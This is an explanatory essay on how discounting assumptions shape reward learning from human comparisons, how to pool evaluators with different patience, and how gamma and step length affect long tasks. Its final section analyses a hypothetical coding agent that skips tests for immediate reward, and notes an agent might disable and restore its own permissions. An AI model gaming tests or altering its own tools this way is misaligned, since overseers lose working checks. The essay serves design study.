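Suppose an evaluator gives an outcome one step away half the weight of an immediate one, so d(1) = 1/2. This person is indifferent between a reward of 10 now and an outcome worth 20 to them that arrives one step later. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 will infer that the later outcome is worth 10/0.9, or about 11.1, and one that assumes γ = 1 will infer 10. If an agent trained on either estimate then chooses between this outcome and a reward of 15, with both available immediately, it will take the 15, although the evaluator would prefer the other outcome. Changing the agent's own discount factor wouldn't help, because this choice involves no delay.

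A designer could try to avoid the error by learning both the discount and the rewards from evaluators' judgements. How well this works depends on what the designer asks the evaluators to do.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate consider a learner that observes a person's actions. They give it unlimited data and the person's true discount function, which is more than any designer has. The person chooses somewhat randomly but favours actions of higher value, and the choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the actions available in each state. If every action in a state became more valuable by the same amount, these probabilities would stay the same, and the learner could not detect the change.

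They prove that the behaviour of a naive or sophisticated person determines these gaps and nothing more. Two reward functions lead to the same behaviour if and only if, in every state, switching from one to the other changes the value of every action by the same amount. There is no such exact result for resolute people, whose choices can depend on the time as well as the state.

The missing information matters when the agent discounts differently from the person. Consider a person with d(1) = 1/2 who chooses between an immediate option and one that comes a step later, and picks each half the time. The options could be treats worth 10 now and 20 later, or chores worth −10 now and −20 later. The same data fit both cases, but an agent with γ = 0.9 would make opposite choices in them. It would wait for the later treat, which it values at 18, but do the immediate chore, because it values the later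 one at −18.

The proof of Skalse and Abate's Theorem 8 uses the same trade. It adds x to the immediate option and x/d(t) to an option t steps away. The person's choices stay the same, but a suitable x reverses the choice of an agent that gives step t a weight other than d(t). So if two discount functions differ at any delay the task allows, then in some environment a reward inferred under one doesn't determine the right behaviour under the other.

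Theorem 9 covers nearly all environments, provided that the two discount functions already differ after one step. The gym example from earlier illustrates this. Buying a membership had a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30, with weights of 1/(1 + t). If we add 20 to the reward for buying and subtract 40 from whatever the person does next at the gym, the two changes cancel from the start, because the person halves the 40. At the gym door, exercising and going home both become worse by 40, so the gap between them stays the same. A naive person still buys the membership and goes home, and a sophisticated person still never buys it. But an agent with γ = 0.9 values the full plan at 8.9 under the original rewards and at −7.1 under the altered ones, so it exercises in the first case and never joins in the second.

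This is a problem for designers who want to infer rewards with a realistic model of human discounting and then give the agent a constant γ. They could instead let the agent discount as the person does. Every reward that fits the data would then produce the same behaviour in that environment, so the ambiguity would do no harm there, but the agent would also waste the membership as the person does.

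The theorems show only that the data can't rule out a misleading reward, not that a learner will choose it. They cover only episodic tasks, which end within a fixed number of steps. Skalse and Abate leave the error in the opening example, a learner with the wrong discount function, for separate study. The most important limit for reward models is that the theorems concern behaviour, while evaluators usually compare clips.

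### What comparisons add

Comparisons between clips can reveal information that behaviour doesn't. Suppose an evaluator compares a one-step clip of someone buying a gym membership with one of someone doing nothing. If the evaluator adds up the rewards in each clip, as the partial return model assumes, they will usually reject the purchase if it is worth −1 and choose it if it is worth 19. The discount factor γ doesn't affect one-step comparisons under this model, so a wrong γ can't distort the rewards that a learner infers from them. Longer clips can then provide evidence about the discount.

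This works only if evaluators judge what happens inside the clip. If they judge by regret, meaning how far the clip departs from optimal decisions, they also consider what comes after it. A one-step comparison then depends on how far each action's value falls below that of the best available action, which is the same kind of information that behaviour provides.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine the right policies even when γ is unknown. Only optimal segments have zero regret, so the evaluator's ranking identifies the optimal segments, and these identify the optimal actions in each state. However, the learner recovers a reward function and a γ that give the right policies together, and the same reward function may give the wrong policies with another γ. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator discounts exponentially. For a hyperbolic evaluator,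 what counts as optimal depends on whether they are resolute, naive or sophisticated.

Knox and colleagues also keep the two together, advising designers to use the evaluator's own γ both to infer rewards and to train the agent. They argue that a learner with the wrong γ will still fit rewards to the judgements, but that it may be impossible to recover the evaluator's optimal policies from those rewards. Even a designer who knew the right γ might struggle to follow this advice because, as they acknowledge, current deep reinforcement learning needs a lower γ than the task's true one. They expect this weakness to be temporary.

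They wrote in 2022 that the subject lacked a rigorous treatment. Research since then has mostly dealt with related problems. Skalse and Abate's theorems are rigorous, but they concern behaviour rather than judgements. Yao and colleagues also study behaviour, and show that if a learner assumes the wrong discount factors for a group of experts, the true reward may not be among the rewards that reproduce the experts' behaviour. *Decoupling Time and Risk* allows general discount functions, but for the agent rather than the evaluator.

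Papers on learning from comparisons still tend to take γ as given. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses γ = 0.999 when computing policies, because an agent that never finishes the task would otherwise score minus infinity. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) models evaluators' choices using discounted returns and treats γ as a fixed part of the task. How to learn an evaluator's discount from comparisons remains largely an open question.

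### Why more data can't separate values from biases

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) aimed to estimate a person's rewards and discount factor γ together from their behaviour, starting from prior beliefs about both. These prior beliefs matter even more when the learner must also infer which choices were mistakes.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule for turning rewards into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could be one that produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are. So a learner that assumes nothing about the planner learns nothing about the rewards, even if it knows what the person would do in every situation.

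Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity fails here, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
- The person values each action for its own sake, and always takes the one they value most.
- The person hates each action they take, and always takes the one they hate most.

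Each of these takes hardly more words, or lines of code, than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation has to add details, such as how strongly this person discounts and whether they foresee their changes of mind. (Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language. They support the claim that realistic explanations are complex with qualitative arguments, not a proof.)

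A designer can exclude the absurd explanations by, for example, allowing only planners that discount hyperbolically. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a *normative assumption*, a belief about what people plausibly want or what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. We constantly make such assumptions about each other. If a friend buys a gym membership and never goes, we assume they wanted to get fit, not that they wanted to give the gym money. People often agree in these judgements, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of shared assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

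For discounting, this means that good data can show how steeply an evaluator's weights fall, given a model of how they choose, but someone has to decide on other grounds whether that steepness is a bias the agent should correct.

### What a change of mind can show

People learn things between an earlier judgement and a later one, which weakens a change of mind as evidence of bias, even though it looks like better evidence because the person contradicts their own earlier judgement. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) examine how much it is weakened in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*.

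In a well-known experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people picked a healthy snack when choosing a week in advance, but only about 20% did when they could choose again on the day. Temptation could explain this, but Strack and Taubinsky reproduce both figures with people who are perfectly time consistent. Suppose that on the day, each person has a 20% chance of feeling overfull, which makes the healthy snack better by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know in advance and the rest do, then 38% + 0.62 × 20%, or about 50%, choose the healthy snack a week ahead. On the day everyone knows, so only the 20% who feel overfull choose it, and everyone who switches to the unhealthy snack does so because they have learned that they aren't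 overfull.

Their main theorem shows that this is a general problem. It applies when the options lie along a line, such as the number of tasks to do today, and each person likes options less the further they are from a favourite. If the researcher knows the person's full advance ranking, the data contradict time consistency only if the person always reverses their ranking of some pair of options later. For example, someone who planned to do half of the work today would have to do less than half every time, whatever happened in between. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment with such a result.

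Estimates of present bias are just as fragile. In another of their examples, a person plans to do 50% of a job on the first of two dates, but on the day chooses 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The present-bias parameter β that fits these numbers depends on what the person learned and when:

| What changes between the plan and the day | β if the cost of effort rises with its square | β if it rises with its cube |
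|---|---|---|
| The person learns how hard work will be on each date, and the two are unrelated | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| The same, but a hard first date also makes the second harder on average | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| The person learns only about the first date, and whatever makes it unusually hard or easy tends to affect the second date even more strongly | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| The person learns only about the first date, and whatever makes it unusually hard or easy tends to affect the second date less strongly | 0.56 | 0.15 |

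A β of 8.17 would mean an implausibly large bias towards the future, but the choices alone don't exclude it. The 50% and 45% roughly match the choices of the Berkeley students who postponed their tedious tasks, so this criticism also weakens some of the best evidence for present bias. For those students, Strack and Taubinsky find that any β between 0.66 and 1.12 fits, even after they discard the most extreme 20% of the individual estimates.

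Halevy's students also had four weeks to learn something new. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, recorded people's plans and followed those people over several dates. They found widespread reversals, but also demand for flexibility, which makes sense if people expect to learn something before they have to act.

Strack and Taubinsky's remedy is to ask people, both in advance and on the day, how much money, payable much later, they would give up to get the option they prefer. If nothing learned in between affects how much that later money is worth to them, a time-consistent person's advance price must equal their average price on the day. Suppose someone would pay $1 in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, they would pay $5 for the healthy snack 20% of the time and $1 for the unhealthy one 80% of the time. Their average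 price for the healthy snack is then 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1, or $0.20. New information can't explain the fall from $1, so this person is time-inconsistent.

The same method measures β. Suppose people say in advance that they would do some extra work for $10, but ask for an average of $12.50 when the work is about to start. Then β is 10/12.5, or 0.8. But people might also raise their price because they had underestimated the work, so the method is more reliable for detecting an inconsistency than for identifying its cause.

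### Questions that separate rewards from delays

In the opening example, the designer could expose the error by asking the evaluator to compare the late outcome with the reward of 15, both without delay. The evaluator would choose the outcome, and neither γ = 0.9 nor γ = 1 can fit both that answer and the earlier one. In general, evaluators need to see the same event at several delays, including none.

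Suppose an evaluator compares a clip containing one good event with a clip in which nothing happens. The evaluator chooses the clip with the event 88% of the time when the event comes at once, 73% when it comes after one step and 66% after two. Under the logistic rule, these shares imply gaps in partial return of 2, 1 and 0.67. The event is the same each time, so dividing each gap by the undelayed gap of 2 gives the discount weights, which are 1, 0.5 and 0.33. These weights fit a hyperbolic curve with k = 1. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 would produce the same first two shares, but would choose the clip with the event 62% of the time after two steps.

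Telling 66% from 62% reliably takes about 600 answers. Larger events at longer delays are more informative. If an event is worth 10 when immediate, the hyperbolic evaluator will choose it 71% of the time when it is delayed by ten steps, and the exponential evaluator only 50%, so about 20 answers are enough. The designer can establish that the event is worth 10 by comparing it, without delay, with slightly better and worse events. The clips must also be long enough to contain the delays that matter for the task.

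This method uses the randomness in people's choices to measure how strongly they prefer one clip, so it needs some randomness to work. Knox and colleagues describe a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. An evaluator who compares the results without error will rank winning above a safe 0, and 0 above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11, but these rankings don't show the difference.

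Careless answers about distant events would look like steeper discounting. A designer can guard against this by adjusting the early event until evaluators split evenly between it and the late one, because random answers don't shift that point. Suppose evaluators split evenly between the late event and a reward of 10 now, but when the late event also happens now, it takes two such rewards together to match it. The late event's weight is then 1/2. This calculation assumes that evaluators add up the events in a clip, so it fails for those who judge a clip by its peak and ending.

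Repeating questions on different dates can show whether an evaluator's discounting is stable, but answers can also change for other reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets in which people scored either conversations with language models or potentially harmful requests. It found that the typical annotator routinely gave similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart, which it counted as inconsistent. Standards can also drift. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people who train an agent often reward it for trying at first and later expect results.

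A designer could therefore repeat some comparisons within a single session to measure noise, and use the same no-delay comparisons on both dates to detect drift. Only a change beyond what noise and drift could explain would suggest that the evaluator's attitude to delay had changed. The designer could also adapt the pricing method by asking, on both dates, how many successful runs next month the evaluator would give up to get a rough report today instead of a better one tomorrow.

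It may also help to ask evaluators about delay. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* already collects people's reasons along with their comparisons. An evaluator who prefers the faster run could say whether there was a deadline, whether they doubted that the slower run would succeed, or whether they just dislike waiting. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as question order, so a designer should vary the order and check the answers against the evaluators' choices. For example, an evaluator who says that timing doesn't matter should still prefer the same event after the designer swaps the delays.

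## Pooling evaluators who discount at different rates

A designer who could measure each evaluator's discounting exactly would still have to combine the results, because developers usually fit one reward model to many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, point out that developers combine the labels anonymously, so the model has no information about who made which choice. People differ widely in patience. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which 86.5% of the variation in patience was between people in the same country. Hiring evaluators from a single country would therefore remove little of this variation.

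### Two consistent people, one inconsistent group

Suppose two evaluators agree on how good every outcome is but discount by different constant factors, γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5. If a designer weights them equally, the group's weight on a reward t steps away is (0.9^t + 0.5^t)/2.

| Steps away | Patient (γ = 0.9) | Impatient (γ = 0.5) | Average | Average ÷ average one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
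| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.0005 | 0.157 | 0.90 |

The group prefers 10 now to 13 one step later, because its average one-step discount factor of 0.70 reduces the 13 to 9.1. When both rewards are ten steps further off, it prefers the 13 (2.04 against 1.75). The patient evaluator prefers the 13 in both cases, and the impatient one prefers the 10. The group's preference changes because the impatient evaluator gives almost no weight to anything ten steps away, which leaves the patient evaluator's preference to determine the result. If the designer averages again with equal weights at step 10, the group switches back to the 10.

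The reversal can appear in ordinary comparison data. If both evaluators follow the logistic rule, 56% of their combined answers favour a reward of 10 now over 13 one step later, but 57% favour the reward of 13 when both rewards are ten steps further away. A designer who treated the answers as one person's would infer hyperbolic discounting.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that when people share a utility function but have different constant discount factors, any weighted sum of their discounted utilities is present-biased. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward at delay t is exactly 1/(1 + t). The calculation is much like Sozou's averaging over hazard rates. A hyperbolic curve can therefore fit a group's answers perfectly and describe none of its members. Pooling can't explain the reversals that Kirby and Herrnstein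 found within individuals, unless one person can also be a group of motives that differ in patience, as Jackson and Yariv suggest.

### A compromise that both evaluators reject

A designer could restore stationarity by giving the group a single γ between the two, such as 0.7. But this can overrule a unanimous group. Here are two three-step segments and their discounted returns:

| Rewards | Patient (γ = 0.9) | Impatient (γ = 0.5) | Compromise (γ = 0.7) |
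|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 140, 0 | 126 | 70 | 98 |
| 47, 0, 100 | 128 | 72 | 96 |

Both evaluators prefer the segment with rewards at the start and end, the impatient one mainly because of the early reward of 47 and the patient one mainly because of the late reward of 100. But the compromise model assigns a higher value to the segment with a single reward in the middle.

Jackson and Yariv prove that every compromise γ fails like this for some pair of sequences. If a smooth group utility function is separable and stationary, and matches the members' preference whenever they all agree, it must use the discount factor of one member. When no two members share a discount factor, it must match that member's preferences entirely. The conflict doesn't arise when each option is a single dated reward, so a designer who tests a compromise γ only on questions like "10 now or 13 later?" won't notice the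 problem.

Majority voting fails in a different way, by producing cyclic preferences. In an example adapted from Jackson and Yariv, three people with γ of 0, 0.5 and 1 compare a steady sequence (10, 10, 10), a late-heavy one (11, 4, 16) and an early-heavy one (12, 4, 13). Two of the three prefer late-heavy to steady, two prefer early-heavy to late-heavy, and two prefer steady to early-heavy.

No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if the model can give each option any score and people compare all pairs equally often, the usual training method instead ranks options by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an option wins. Each sequence here wins half its comparisons, so the model scores all three equally, although the late-heavy one has the highest total utility (59, against 58.25 for early-heavy and 57.5 for steady). When people choose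 without error, someone who barely cares about a distant reward has as much influence as someone who cares a lot. The two evaluators from the earlier example would then split evenly between the 10 and the 13 at every delay, and their combined answers would show no reversal.

### Keeping the plan by changing the weights

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's theorem rules out only stationarity, so by Halevy's proposition a group can still be time consistent if it gives up time invariance. They show that a group maximising a weighted sum keeps its plans exactly when it multiplies each member's weight by that member's own γ at every step. After ten steps, the patient evaluator in the example has 99.7% of the weight. The group then values the 13 at 11.7 and waits for it, as planned.

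Millner and Heal defend these shifting weights with a story about identical twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. A planner who went back to equal weights ten years later would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair. Their defence is weaker when the members of the group change. For example, each generation that decides how much oil to extract from a national deposit will probably follow its own views, whatever earlier generations planned.

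An agent that serves the same people throughout a task is closer to the case of the twins. But Ada loses influence only after she has enjoyed her money. If the early steps of a task offer no reward, the impatient evaluators lose their influence over the later steps and get nothing in return.

Experiments give mixed evidence on how people combine such preferences. In Jackson and Yariv (2014), *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, subjects chose for groups whose members had assigned discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects were present-biased and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal object that the subjects made only one-off choices, which test stationarity but not time consistency. *Patience and time consistency in collective decisions* (Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon, 2025) followed choices over time and let group members tell each other how they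 intended to vote. Groups were patient and consistent, although individuals were neither. A panel of evaluators who discuss their judgements might therefore behave quite differently from an average of their separate labels.

### Why the reward needs a memory

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) derives the same rule for the weights from axioms for agents that act under uncertainty. Its example is a procrastinator who can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with γ = 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with γ = 0.9.

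| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the procrastinator faces the same choice with the same values, so they play again and end up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

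Pitis proves that no Markov reward can fix this in general. He assumes that the separate objectives and their combination satisfy the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency, and that the combination ranks two plans equally whenever every objective does. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂.

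Now compare two plans that both begin with the same action. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in value between them, on each objective, just after that action. There are two ways to calculate the combined difference just before it:

- Discount each objective, then add: w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂
- Add the objectives, then discount by a common factor Γ: Γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

The results must agree for every pair of plans. Plans that differ only on objective 1 require Γ = γ₁, and plans that differ only on objective 2 require Γ = γ₂, so the two objectives must have the same discount factor. The argument also applies to discounts that vary with the situation, as in Pitis's 2019 framework.

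The solution is to let the weights depend on history. The agent stores a current weight y for each objective and multiplies it by γ/Γ after every step, using that objective's γ. The combined reward is y₁r₁ + y₂r₂, which is Markov once the state includes the weights. Storing whole histories instead could make the number of states grow exponentially with history length.

If Γ = 1 and both weights start at 1, then after one step of play the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43, or 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. Any other Γ gives the same plan, because the weights compensate for it.

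If each γ is constant, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed, so a clock is enough to track them. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul et al., 2026) shows that an agent can need a clock even when everyone receives identical rewards. Alice (γ = 2/3) and Bob (γ = 1/3) own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they renovate, each will lose $1 million that year and earn $6 million a year afterwards. Alice wants to renovate at once, and Bob wants never to renovate. The sum of their discounted payoffs is $13 million if they renovate at once, $13.5 million if they never do, and $14.1 million if they wait exactly two years. An agent without a clock can't follow that last plan, and if it chooses at random each year whether to renovate, it can achieve at most about $13.7 million.

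Bahmani and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finding the best plan with a clock, as long as the discount factors aren't extremely close together. Finding the best plan without a clock is NP-hard, so leaving out the clock doesn't save computation. After a finite number of steps, the best plan follows the wishes of the most patient person, and the others' wishes matter only when that person is indifferent.

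### Historical discounting

Perfect consistency also gives the people who set the initial weights control over everything that follows. This is hard to defend for an agent that outlasts them or keeps working while their preferences change. Pitis proposes *historical discounting*, which gradually forgets old weights. After each step, an objective's weight becomes

y_new = η × (γ/Γ) × y_old + (1 − η) × w

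where w is the weight that the current generation would give the objective, and η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1, the first generation's plan stands forever. With η = 0, every generation starts afresh, which brings back the procrastination.

In Pitis's numerical test, people who start as procrastinators come to value occasional play over the first ten steps. The table shows what the agent does and how much the first generation values the result.

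| η | What the agent does | Value to the first generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the first generation loses only 3% of its value, and later generations get the occasional play they want. The loss is small because the first generation discounts distant steps and so cares little about them. Pitis also considers resetting the weights every N steps, but in the original example this would make the agent play again after every reset.

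The agent is no longer fully time consistent, and the designer has to choose η. The choice of Γ now matters too, because it determines the size of the old weights relative to the new ones. Pitis calls this choice a normative question and leaves it open. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) still lists forgetting the past and accommodating different time preferences among the open problems for systems that serve many people.

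### What each option costs

A *common γ* is the simplest option and needs no clock, but it can distort the rewards as well as override the evaluators' own discount rates. Suppose an event that both evaluators value at 10 happens ten steps into a clip. On average, they consider it as good as an immediate reward of 1.75. A model that assumes γ = 0.7 and matches this average will give the event a reward of 62 instead of 10.

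A *separate model for each evaluator* avoids that error by interpreting each person's answers with their own γ, but developers have to record who gave each label and collect much more data. Dai and Fleisig (2024) note in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that evaluators compare only some of the possible outputs, with no guarantee about who judges which. Fitting one shared reward function and a separate γ for each person, as Yao and colleagues did with demonstrations, would need less data but assumes evaluators disagree only about timing.

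Siththaranjan and colleagues' method keeps the labels anonymous and learns a range of scores for each output. It detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in a dataset that mixed labels for both. A range that widened when the same event came later would be a good clue that people differed in patience, though a wide range alone wouldn't show this.

Separate models don't tell the agent what to do when the evaluators disagree. *Adding memory to the reward* does, and it respects each person's γ while keeping the agent to its plan. But the designer still has to estimate every γ and decide when the clock starts, and the most patient evaluators end up in control. Evaluators would then have a reason to exaggerate their patience. (Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary pooling already gives people reasons to misreport their preferences.)

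For tasks that end soon, it is probably most practical to estimate a γ for each evaluator when inferring the rewards, and then give the agent a single γ. Pitis notes that his impossibility result would no longer apply if there were an objective time preference to impose on everyone, but he doesn't claim that there is one. The designer would therefore have to choose the agent's γ, and should check it against sequences with rewards at three or more dates, where the agent might go against every evaluator's preference. Memory is worth adding when an agent serves the same people for a long time and ought to respect their differences in patience, as with Alice and Bob's hotel.

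## What each assumption does to an agent on a long task

Suppose a coding agent can skip a slow set of tests. Skipping them earns 20 points of reward immediately but lets through a bug, which causes a failure 500 steps later that loses 100 points. If delay doesn't matter, the shortcut loses 80 points overall. Whether the agent takes it depends on what its designer assumed about how evaluators value time.

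### The shortcut with a constant discount factor

An agent with a constant γ weighs the failure at 100 × γ^500 when it reaches the shortcut.

| γ | Gain | Weight of the failure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.7 | Takes the shortcut |
| 0.999 | 20 | 60.6 | Refuses |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | Refuses |

The agent is indifferent when γ = 0.2^(1/500), or about 0.9968. Christiano and colleagues used 0.99 for Atari games and 0.995 for simulated robots, and an agent with either value would take the shortcut. An agent can be time-consistent and still give little weight to the distant future. Seen from 100 steps earlier, the gain and the failure both shrink by the factor γ^100, so the agent plans to take the shortcut and then does.

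A designer can quickly check a discount factor γ by computing the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). An event that many steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one five times as far away keeps less than 1%. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and the failure lies five horizons away, while with γ = 0.999, the horizon is 1,000 steps and the failure lies half a horizon away. A designer can also choose the weight w that an event T steps away should have, then calculate γ = w^(1/T). For an event 10,000 steps away to keep half its weight, γ must be about 0.99993.

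Discounting at a constant rate is equivalent to assuming a constant risk that the run will end, so an agent with γ = 0.99 acts as if each step had a 1% chance of ending it. If the run won't be interrupted, the agent is discounting later rewards for a risk that doesn't exist.

### Changing the length of a step

The discount factor γ applies per step, so its effect depends on how long a step lasts. If a designer makes each step c times as long, γ has to become γ^c to keep the same discount rate per unit of time.

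If the designer makes the agent act four times as often, the failure comes after 2,000 shorter steps. If γ stays at 0.999, the failure now weighs 13.5 instead of 60.6 and the agent takes the shortcut, even though the task and the evaluators haven't changed. The right value is 0.999^(1/4), or about 0.99975. With hyperbolic weights, the designer would divide k by four. Rewards that arrive at every step also need rescaling, or a small penalty per step will add up to four times as much per minute.

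This mistake is easy to make with language models because a "step" can mean different things. *GEM* distinguishes between treating a single token, a whole response, or the entire interaction as a step. If a response has 1,000 tokens, a γ of 0.99 per response corresponds to about 0.99999 per token. A γ of 0.99 per token would leave only 0.004% of a reward's weight after one response. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports a similar result for agents on a simulated shopping site. Setting γ to 0.99 was stable and near-optimal when each turn counted as a step, but γ had to stay at 1 when each token did.

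Turns also differ in length. An agent may read a file in one turn and wait an hour for tests in the next, but a fixed γ per turn discounts both turns equally. A designer who cares about waiting time could set γ per minute and raise it to the number of minutes each turn took.

### The shortcut with varying and hyperbolic discounts

In Pitis's framework, the weight of the failure is the product of the discounts for the steps before it. Suppose the discount is 0.99 for each step of active work and 1 for each step spent waiting for a program to finish. The agent refuses the shortcut if fewer than about 160 of the 500 steps are active work, because 0.99^160 is about 0.2. But after taking the shortcut, the agent can reduce the weight of the coming failure by working instead of waiting. This is fine if the discounts express what evaluators want, but if a network learned them from noisy data, the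 agent can exploit errors in them.

With hyperbolic weights such as d(t) = 1/(1 + 0.01t), the agent changes its mind about the shortcut as the shortcut gets closer.

| Steps until the shortcut | Weighted gain | Weighted cost | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 14.3 | Refuse |
| 25 | 16.0 | 16.0 | Equal |
| 0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | Take it |

The three kinds of agent from the gym example handle this conflict differently:

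- A *naive* agent plans to refuse and then takes the shortcut. Judged from 100 steps earlier, this is worth 10 − 14.3, or −4.3.
- A *resolute* agent refuses, which is worth 0. When it arrives, it still uses the weights from its original plan. The failure's weight relative to the gain is then (1/7)/(1/2), or 2/7, so the failure costs 28.6 against a gain of 20.
- A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would give in. At the start, it would pay up to 4.3 to remove the option, for instance by giving up its permission to skip tests. If it can't remove the option, it takes the shortcut just as the naive agent does.

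The removal also has to be permanent, because when the sophisticated agent arrives, it would give up as much as 3.3 to get the option back. A designer might not want an agent that works to disable its own tools and then to restore them.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is less dangerous here. With δ = 0.999, an agent that refuses the shortcut in advance gives in on arrival only if β × 60.6 is less than 20, which means β is below 0.33. In the experiments described earlier, the average values of β that researchers fitted to people's choices were above 0.7, and present bias of that size wouldn't make this agent take the shortcut.

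If the hyperbolic curve reflects uncertainty about risk, as in Sozou's account, the agent also refuses. After 100 steps without an interruption, its estimate of the risk has fallen enough to halve k to 0.005. The failure then weighs 100/3.5, or 28.6 again.

A model that scores the whole trajectory penalizes the shortcut under almost any rule, provided the trajectory includes the failure. Compared with a run worth 0 throughout, the shortcut lowers the total to −80 and the average per step to −0.16. Under the peak-end rule, the shortcut scores −50 even if the run ends calmly, because the worst moment counts for half the score.

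### What a 100-step clip leaves out

All these calculations assume that the reward model accounts for the failure. Suppose evaluators compare clips of 100 steps. A clip that starts at the shortcut shows the gain of 20 and ends 400 steps before the failure. Evaluators who judge only what they see will almost always prefer it to a clip of the agent running its tests, so the reward model learns to reward skipping tests.

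Other clips may show the failure. In a run of 1,000 steps with the failure well away from either end, about one random clip in nine contains it. The reward model can then learn that failures are bad, but no clip connects the failure to the shortcut. The agent has to learn that connection during its own training, and its γ determines how much the later failure counts against the shortcut.

If training runs stop before step 500, no clip shows the failure. The learned reward then doesn't penalize it, so even an agent with γ = 1 takes the shortcut. To prevent this, the designer needs longer clips, a summary of what happened later, or evaluators who can predict the failure when they see the tests being skipped.

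### Combining many exponential learners

Training an agent with hyperbolic weights is difficult because the Bellman equation doesn't hold for them. However, a hyperbolic curve is an average of exponential curves, and the equation holds for each of those. Fedus and colleagues use the identity

1/(1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. When k = 1, every γ has the same weight. When k = 0.01, as in the shortcut example, more than 99% of the weight falls on values of γ above 0.95.

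A computer can't train infinitely many learners, so the team chose a finite set of discount factors. One neural network processes the agent's observations and has a separate output for each discount factor. Each output learns the usual way, and a weighted sum of the outputs approximates the hyperbolic value of an action.

They first tested this in a simple environment called Pathworld, where an agent chooses one of several paths. Path i gives a reward of i but is i² steps long. At the start of each run, the environment draws a hidden hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, which determines the agent's risk of dying at each step. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05 should then give the correct value of each path. The method's mean squared error was 0.002, while agents with a single γ had errors between 0.57 and 2.81.

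The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on correct assumptions about risk. Doubling k from its correct value raised the agent's error to 0.49. When the hazard rate came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, hardly better than the 0.266 of an exponential agent with γ = 0.975. Pathworld also can't show whether an agent would change its mind, because the agent makes only one decision.

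The team then added the method to Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent, and improved its results in 14 of 19 Atari games. Another version learned values for all the discount factors but acted on only one of them, and it did nearly as well, so the hyperbolic choices weren't the reason for the improvement. Predicting rewards over several horizons apparently helped the network learn useful features of the games.

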